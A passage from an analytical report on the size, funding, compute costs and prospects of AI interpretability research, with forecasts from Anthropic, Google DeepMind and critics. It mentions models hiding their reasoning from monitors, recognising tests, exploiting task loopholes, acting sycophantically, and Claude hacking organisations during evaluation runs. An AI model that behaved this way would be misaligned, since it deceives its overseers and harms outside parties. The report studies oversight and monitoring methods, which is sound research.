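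The figure of 122 could be too high or too low. The list puts each organisation under only one heading, so the figure may include people at Anthropic who do other safety work. It excludes everyone at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which are listed under other headings with 30 and 15 safety staff. Neither company seems to have published the size of its interpretability team. A researcher at one listed university centre said that the centre had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed, and that the list omitted many Chinese groups.

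All three counts miss most of the students and academics who spend part of their time on interpretability, and there are probably many of them. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that more than 600 people attended the field's 2025 workshop at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. That is at least four times Ho's estimate, though some attendees surely came only out of curiosity.

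Counts of papers would include these part-time researchers, but the available counts each cover only one year. The NeurIPS workshop had run only once before, in 2024. BlackboxNLP, an older workshop on analysing language models, lists 28 full papers for 2025 in its *Accepted Papers*. For ICLR 2025, another large conference, the researcher Alice Rigg searched the submissions for words such as "mechanistic", "feature" and "sparse", skimmed about 4,000 titles, and collected more than 120 relevant papers. Her count depends on her keywords and her judgement of each title. Repeating her search for every year since 2020 would give a usable trend.

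Capabilities research is even harder to count, because many papers on efficiency, data or training methods could contribute to it. For a rough sense of scale, IntuitionLabs reports about 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS 2025. If each of Ho's 150 researchers had submitted one paper, they would have accounted for 0.7% of the total. This understates interpretability's relative size, because students write many of its papers and most of the other authors do not build frontier models.

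### Goodfire and private investment

Goodfire is the clearest example of private investment in interpretability, because interpretability is its whole business. The company started in 2024 under Ho, Dan Balsam and chief scientist Tom McGrath, according to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*. Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) reports that it raised $50 million in April 2025, less than a year after its founding.

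Anthropic was among the investors. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, called mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making neural networks understandable and steerable. Anthropic contributed only $1 million, or 2% of the round, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, but this was its first direct investment in another startup.

In February 2026 Goodfire raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Techmeme's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B* gives its total funding as $209 million. The valuation is the price investors put on the whole company, not money Goodfire can spend.

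Some of this money will pay for work that has little to do with frontier language models. Silicon Valley Daily reports that Goodfire also studies scientific models and found a new class of biological markers for Alzheimer's disease in one of them. The company is also building a "model design environment", a platform for examining and changing models. It says one of its methods halved a large language model's false statements. A developer would want that improvement for commercial reasons, so part of the investment in interpretability could equally count as investment in capabilities.

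OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion in the summer of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, published that November. According to IT之家's summary of the report, OpenAI was investigating safety incidents involving its models and hoped Goodfire's technology would help explain them. Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers.

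The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* adds that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, whose neuron audit other researchers dispute. The talks did not lead to a sale, so $5 billion is only a price that one buyer considered. That price is still about 24 times the total Goodfire had raised, which suggests that demand from frontier developers has risen much faster than the number of people who can do interpretability research.

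On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Goodfire and three other outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI and analyse models during training. Their work will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but Goodfire also plans to publish findings.

This could reduce the lag for outside researchers, but thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the access falls short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. The teams are also small. Apollo Research, another of the four, is sending six people for four months, a total of two person-years.

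### Grants and wages

Much of the money outside companies comes from philanthropy. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* puts total funding for AI safety in 2024 at $110 million to $130 million. This figure is second-hand and does not list interpretability separately, but if it is right, philanthropists gave interpretability at most $130 million that year.

Government funding is even less clear. Longterm Wiki's *Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for investment in interpretability, but that does not establish how much the government spends. The same page gives three ranges for worldwide spending on the field: $10 to 100 million a year, $50 to 100 million, and $75 to 150 million. It does not show the calculations behind them, so these figures are doubtful even where other sources present them as established totals.

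Anthropic advertised a job at a base salary of $340,000 to $425,000 and listed familiarity with mechanistic interpretability as an advantage. As a rough check, if all of Ho's 150 researchers earned that much, their base pay would total $51 million to $64 million a year. Most academics and students earn far less, but the estimate leaves out shares, benefits and computing, which can cost more than the salary at a large laboratory.

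On the same assumptions, Goodfire's $150 million funding round could pay about 130 researchers for three years if the company spent nothing on computing. That is almost as many people as Ho thought the whole field had in 2025, though Goodfire would have trouble finding that many to hire.

### Comparing the money

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. That is almost 5,000 times Goodfire's $150 million, but the two figures measure different things.

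Goodfire's $150 million was a one-time sum that it will presumably spend over several years, whereas the $725 billion is one year of capital spending. That spending covers buildings and chips that last for years, but it excludes most salaries. The four companies also use their data centres for search, advertising and cloud customers. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the four, although they rent computing from some of them. The interpretability teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are funded from their companies' own budgets, so neither Goodfire's funding nor the philanthropic total includes them.

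Comparing estimated spending on each side over one year is fairer. The table makes this comparison under two sets of assumptions, one chosen to make the difference small and the other to make it large.

| | Small difference | Large difference |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researchers in 2026 | 300 | 150 |
| Yearly cost of each, with computing | $2 million | $200,000 |
| Interpretability spending | $600 million | $30 million |
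| Share of the $725 billion for frontier AI | 10% | 100% |
| Frontier spending | $72.5 billion | $725 billion |
| Ratio | About 120 | About 24,000 |

Only the 150 and the $725 billion come from published figures, and Ho gave the 150 as an upper limit for the previous year. The range is very wide, but at both ends frontier developers spend at least a hundred times as much on building and running models as anyone spends on explaining them, unless much less than a tenth of the capital spending goes to frontier AI.

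The trend is harder to judge than the size of the difference. Capital spending grew by 77% in the latest year. If it kept growing at that rate while interpretability spending doubled every year, a thousandfold difference would take more than 50 years to disappear. Doubling is roughly how fast the interpretability workforce might have grown between the estimates of 50 and 150.

Equal spending is not a sensible target, because a developer has to buy computing for every question users ask, while researchers need to explain a circuit only once, as long as the model does not change. Interpretability could keep up with much less money if its methods needed little computing and its findings carried over to new models. It is easier to check how much computing the methods need than whether the findings carry over.

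### What a dictionary costs to train

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes computing power in two main steps. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text to collect its activations, then train the SAE on them.

Collecting activations takes little computing compared with training the model. Goodfire ran Kimi K2 Thinking on 3 billion tokens. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so with 32 billion parameters in use the total is

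2 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

This is about 0.006% of the model's pretraining compute.

The dictionary itself can cost much more. Anthropic found that its compute is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps, if everything else stays the same. Twice as many features trained for twice as many steps therefore take four times the compute. For an SAE with n latents on vectors of length d, trained on T tokens, a rough formula is

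6 × (2nd) × T,

because the encoder and decoder each contain n × d weights, and training takes about six operations per weight for each token.

OpenAI's largest SAE for GPT-4 had about 16.8 million latents and was trained on 40 billion tokens. The length of GPT-4's vectors is not public. If they are as long as GPT-3's (12,288 numbers), the formula gives about 1 × 10²³ FLOP, which is a third of the compute used to train GPT-3 and about 0.5% of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. The actual compute may be as little as a sixth of this, since only a few latents are active on each token and an efficient program can skip most of the work for the others.

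A company that has just trained GPT-4 has enough compute to train an SAE of this size, but the SAE covers only one layer. By the same formula, SAEs for 96 layers, the number in GPT-3, would take about 45% of GPT-4's training compute. A single-layer SAE with 100 times as many latents would take about 2,000 times as much compute as the original SAE, which is more than nine times GPT-4's training compute. Efficient programs would lower both figures, but the second would still exceed GPT-4's training compute.

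These calculations help explain the coverage gap. A laboratory can afford to look inside every new model even on a small interpretability budget, so the lag can stay short. But a nearly complete dictionary for every layer would take so much computing that less would be left for the next frontier model, and no developer has come close to using that much on interpretability.

### What a natural language autoencoder costs

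A natural language autoencoder (NLA) has a different pattern of costs. Each training step uses one activation, for which the first copy of the model writes about 500 tokens of explanation. Let N be the number of parameters that the model uses on each token. Writing the explanation takes 2N operations per token, and training on it takes another 6N. If the second copy stops two-thirds of the way through the model, training it takes about 4N. The total for one activation is then

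500 × (2N + 6N + 4N) = 6,000N.

Pretraining takes 6N operations per token, so one activation takes as much computation as pretraining on 1,000 tokens. A million activations would take as much as pretraining on a billion tokens, which is less than 0.01% of the 15.5 trillion that Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2. Training might involve several explanations for each activation, but even with ten, the total would stay below 0.1%.

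Using an NLA is the part that takes a lot of computing. The model needs about 2N operations to read a token, while the NLA needs about 1,000N to write 500 tokens about it. Explaining every token of a text therefore takes about 500 times as much computing as reading the text. Checking 1 token in 500 would roughly double the computing for that text, and checking 1 in 50,000 would add 1%.

A developer that wants to monitor a model in daily use will probably run probes on everything and save NLAs for suspicious cases. That would narrow the adequacy gap only for problems the probes can detect, because the developer would never run NLAs on the rest.

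### AI agents as interpretability researchers

The headcounts matter less if AI systems can do the research. Goodfire wrote in 2025 that it was using automated agents for interpretability and getting promising results. It now sells an agent called Silico. According to AI Engineer, Silico takes a research goal from a user, plans experiments, runs them on several computers and returns results that a person can inspect. The description is promotional and includes no success rate.

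The best measurements come from the auditing game with the hidden motive, where pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate from 13% to 42%. This improvement makes AI labour attractive, since a laboratory can start a hundred investigations as easily as one. But the gain is smaller than one might hope, because if attempts were independent, just four would include at least one success about 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). Either the agents tended to make the same mistakes, or the pooling process often failed to recognise a correct answer.

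Agents also seem better at running experiments than at judging what the results mean, as AuditBench and METR's test of model-designed evaluations both suggest.

Some interpretability tasks suit AI agents well because a computer can score the results. An agent can try hundreds of SAE designs and keep the one with the lowest error, or rewrite a neuron's description until it predicts the neuron's activity. But an agent may also optimise a bad score. If it spent a month on the two SAE metrics that Chanin rejected, it could greatly improve the scores while making the SAEs worse. AI labour can't help much with such tasks until people write better benchmarks, which takes judgement that agents lack.

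The main objection to counting on AI labour is that the same agents speed up capabilities research. METR thought the agents probably explained most of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. Interpretability would need to speed up by a similar amount to keep its relative pace, but no one seems to have published a comparable estimate for it.

Whether AI agents narrow or widen the gap between the two fields depends largely on which has more work that only people can do. Suppose agents take over 80% of interpretability work and finish it almost instantly. The remaining 20% still takes as long as before, so research can go at most five times as fast. If agents take over 90% of capabilities work, that field can go up to ten times as fast. Interpretability would then progress faster than ever but still fall further behind. These percentages are invented and could just as well be reversed, since training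 a larger model also requires waiting for chips and power, which agents cannot speed up.

AI labour would also make the size of the interpretability effort depend less on how many people know how to do it and more on how much computing developers are willing to take from their next model. A laboratory can't easily hire 100 more interpretability researchers when the world has a few hundred at most, but it can assign more computing to agents within a day. In the table's more cautious case, 1% of frontier spending would be $725 million a year, more than the highest estimate for the entire field.

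## What researchers and laboratories have predicted, and how they changed course

Some of the people who know most about interpretability have made public forecasts about it, and two leading company teams have changed their plans. Their judgement bears mainly on the adequacy gap, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment because nearly all of them have something to gain. Dario Amodei runs a company that sells AI models and hopes interpretability will give it a commercial advantage. Dan Hendrycks, a prominent sceptic, recommends a rival approach that he helped develop. Forecasters also seldom state exactly what would prove them wrong. Decisions deserve somewhat more weight than statements, because moving researchers to new work means giving up some of the old.

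### Amodei's race and the aim for 2027

In April 2025 Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, described a race between interpretability and model intelligence, with intelligence ahead. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He also bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI, an "MRI for AI". If that took 5 to 10 years, powerful AI could arrive three to nine years before the tool for checking it.

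Anthropic also had an earlier, more modest goal of reaching the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei did not define a test for this. The closest he came was describing a "brain scan", a checkup with a high probability of finding a wide range of issues, including deception, power-seeking and weaknesses that let users bypass a model's safeguards.

An adequate test of Anthropic's goal would have to specify which problems count, how often auditors must find them, and how many false alarms are acceptable. It would also have to show that auditors found the problems through interpretability, since ordinary conversations with a model reveal many of them. AuditBench, which has 14 planted behaviours, could provide a rough version. Anthropic might count as having met the goal if auditors using interpretability tools found at least 8 of the 14 in 90%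 of their attempts, and rarely reported problems in a harmless model.

No published result comes close to this, and tools that read activations helped only a little even on AuditBench's easiest models. The best tool of any kind averaged 58%, but even that average does not show whether auditors can reliably detect most of the behaviours. They would be doing so if they found the same 58% of behaviours every time, but they could also average 58% by finding each behaviour only 58% of the time.

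As of December 2026, the goal remains unmet on the public evidence, although "by 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year. Anthropic may have better unpublished results.

The company has since set a much more precise goal for a different kind of safety work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a February 2026 plan to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. By 1 January 2027, the method had to match or exceed the combined findings of everyone in the company's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for such discoveries. Anthropic compared the two and declared the goal complete on 6 October. It judged its own work, but it had said in advance what it would compare, and the interpretability goal includes no such comparison.

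Amodei's forecast of powerful AI is also hard to check, because he said only that it could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and a later arrival would not contradict that.

In 2025 Amodei hoped that limits on chip exports would give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, some of which they could spend on interpretability. By late 2026 he was asking the industry to slow down. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that he put the usual American lead over Chinese models at six to 12 months. Before adopting major changes to its algorithms, Anthropic will also check how they affect people's ability to monitor a model.

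Six weeks is only 1 to 2% of the 5 to 10 years in his forecast, so the delay alone does little to change the race. It was still costly for a company that had just gone public. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Anthropic had raised $81 billion in a record stock market debut 11 days earlier.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

The field's ambitious goal was to reverse-engineer a whole network. In a 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues hoped that success might even let researchers anticipate safety problems in models that did not exist yet (quoted in testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*).

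Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from this goal during 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and seven colleagues published on 1 December 2025, gives the reasons. The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviours that now mattered, which involved large models, long reasoning and outside tools. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) still left large errors, and when researchers disabled one part of a model, other parts often compensated, which obscured what the disabled part had done. Models built to be easy to interpret showed no sign of becoming cheap enough to use at the frontier.

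The team also saw an opportunity to study real safety problems instead of imagined ones, because recent models show behaviours such as recognising tests and exploiting loopholes in their tasks. Its leading example was Anthropic's suppression of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Google DeepMind, the best method there used a direction computed from a single pair of contrasting prompts. SAEs did not outperform it, although the field had spent far more effort on them.

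Under the new approach, a project starts with a practical goal and a proxy task, which is a smaller problem with a measurable result. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently during tests, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. Researchers try simple methods first, such as prompts and probes, and develop more complicated ones only if those fail. For open-ended work, the team aims to explore for two weeks and then look for a task that tests whether the findings are useful.

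Google DeepMind says that measuring SAEs this way from the start would have saved time. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and lowered their reconstruction error, but could not say what that meant for practical tasks. It now considers full reverse engineering one bet among several and does not rule out success.

Some critics think the new approach gives up too much. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small, practical steps.

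The forum post *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to judging interpretability, which takes extra work, only by comparison with methods that never look inside the model. It argues that the research that survives would then be whatever wins that comparison, whether or not anyone understands the model better. AuditBench shows how this could happen, since a sparse autoencoder can reveal something true about a model and still do worse than a tool that varies the first words of the model's answers.

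### Anthropic's new priorities

A year later Anthropic announced a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) says that the team had long focused mainly on understanding the full mechanisms of neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components. It now focuses more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It has not turned entirely to applied work, because it is also studying how models think at other levels of abstraction.

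This is partly because reading a model's written reasoning may no longer be enough. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey concludes that tools for monitoring activations have become more urgent.

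Anthropic also needs to explain things its models have already done. In July 2026, it reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Investigators can establish from command records that a break-in happened, but they also want to know whether the model was representing its target as a simulation when it acted. Interpretability might provide evidence of that.

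### Did the ambitious goal fail, or did the tools become useful?

These decisions may have been an admission that full understanding was falling further out of reach, or a sign that interpretability had become good enough to use. For Google DeepMind, the dates suggest that disappointment came first. The team gave SAEs a lower priority in March 2025 after they did worse than simple probes. In *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, which Wiblin recorded that July, Nanda said that the idea of fully understanding a model "hasn't really panned out" and that he saw no realistic way to give the robust guarantees some people want. Anthropic did not release Sonnet 4.5, the DeepMind team's leading example of a useful application, until September.

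Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a similar account of the wider field. Teams that mapped the same model got different results, and a feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no obvious connection to religion. Researchers then stopped looking for one technique that would explain everything. The blog also reports renewed excitement in 2026, so researchers were disappointed with that goal more than with the whole field.

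Anthropic has stronger evidence that interpretability is useful. Its natural language autoencoders (NLAs) helped explain why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in the wrong language. NLAs explain only part of what a model is doing, but that was enough for this investigation.

However, a laboratory may also use weak tools because it urgently needs answers and has nothing better. Two of Lindsey's reasons fit this explanation well, as they concern models that hide more of their reasoning and behave in ways that need investigating. The move to applied work is therefore poor evidence that the adequacy gap has narrowed.

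The decisions are clearer evidence about the coverage gap, because two of the best-equipped teams no longer treat a complete explanation of a frontier model as their main goal. Their choice will also slow work on full reverse engineering, so slow progress over the next two years would not prove that the goal is impossible.

Some researchers have not moved away from mechanistic interpretability. In October 2026 Cammarata wrote that its outlook might be far better than he had feared, although an observer quoted by thezvi noticed much more excitement at OpenAI among people outside interpretability than among researchers in the field.

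### Hendrycks's argument from compression

Hendrycks thinks the ambitious goal was wrong from the beginning. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) point out in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can hold in mind might have to fit in a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. That would mean compressing the model about a billionfold. If so short a description captured the model's behaviour, it should be possible to build a far smaller model that did the same things.

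A shorter explanation has to leave something out, and it tends to keep common patterns and lose rare exceptions. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that the danger often lies in these exceptions, which is a strong reason not to treat a high coverage figure as proof of safety.

It is less convincing as an argument that interpretability cannot help. An explanation of a model could be as long as an encyclopedia and still be useful if people could look up the part they needed. Someone investigating why a model lied in one conversation does not need an explanation of unrelated parts of the model.

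Hendrycks and Hiscott also say that interpretability has a poor track record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly determine a model's answer, hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random numbers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different set of texts. The study of Chinchilla took months, and the explanation it produced worked less well when the format of the questions changed slightly.

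They recommend working from the top down, as meteorologists do when they study weather systems instead of tracing every molecule. Researchers would look for patterns across many neurons that correspond to something like honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. The simple direction that worked on Sonnet 4.5 is close to this approach, and their article appeared four months before that model's release, which counts in their favour. But their judgement that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" now looks too harsh, given that NLAs and attribution graphs contributed to the audit of Opus 4.6.

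### Potts's replies and the success story he wanted

In August 2025, Christopher Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford University, answered several kinds of sceptic in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a paper for a meeting organised by Goodfire and Anthropic (Potts, 2025). To those who think networks are too complex to understand, he replies that people built these systems and can examine every part of them, while biologists make progress without either advantage. The comparison is fair for a network on its own, but harder to apply to an agent whose behaviour also depends on websites, other programs and people.

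Potts argues that interpretability has improved AI, which some sceptics deny. He cites a 2013 method that helped researchers design a better image classifier, and the discovery of induction heads, which led to better designs for other language models. He also rejects the idea that making models larger is always more effective than using insights from analysis. For example, transformers need a way to represent word order. Researchers studied the limits of an early scheme and found others that work on much longer texts, which larger models alone would not have achieved.

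These examples show that studying networks can pay off, but Potts counts informal analysis by engineers as interpretability. That definition is so broad that nearly any improvement that began with someone examining a model would support his case. He also lists fields that people dismissed before they became important, such as number theory before modern encryption. A fair comparison would include dismissed fields that never became useful.

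Potts concedes the most on safety. When an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI changed its training and instructions to fix it. As far as the public knows, nobody needed to find a circuit inside the model to do this. Potts wrote that he would have been convinced if advanced interpretability had played a meaningful part, but he still had no success story to point to. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely first on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and invest in interpretability for when such tests stopped working.

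The investigation into why Opus 4.6 answered in the wrong language partly provides the story he was missing. Nobody had planted the fault, and evidence from inside the model helped the researchers find its cause. But answering in Russian is less serious than deception, people could see it without any special tool, and the account comes from Anthropic itself. A more convincing case would be one in which researchers found a serious flaw in a model's activations before anyone noticed it in the model's behaviour.

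### How past forecasts turned out

Very few interpretability forecasts made since 2020 had both a deadline and a clear test, and none of those deadlines seems to have passed. The closest to a resolved forecast comes from Google DeepMind's SAE research. The team predicted that probes built from interpretable latents would work better on unfamiliar data, and later reported that this was largely false.

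| Prediction or goal | When | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE probes will work better on unfamiliar data (Google DeepMind) | Before March 2025 | Largely false |
| Very powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027 (Amodei) | April 2025 | Too loosely worded to fail |
| Interpretability reliably detects most model problems by 2027 (Anthropic) | April 2025 | Not shown; no agreed test |
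| A reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years (Amodei) | April 2025 | Open until 2030 to 2035 |

OpenAI's researchers had similarly expected the error of SAEs to keep falling towards zero, but their measurements suggested it would level off above zero. Both expectations were too optimistic, but two cases are not enough to show that the field is usually overconfident. Researchers had also worried that SAEs might not work at all on large models, but that worry proved wrong.

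Sceptics' predictions have been no more exact. In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, Hendrycks called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and noted that he had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, his 2021 list of research priorities. That shows he held his view early, but leaving a topic off a list does not specify a date or a result that could have proved him wrong.
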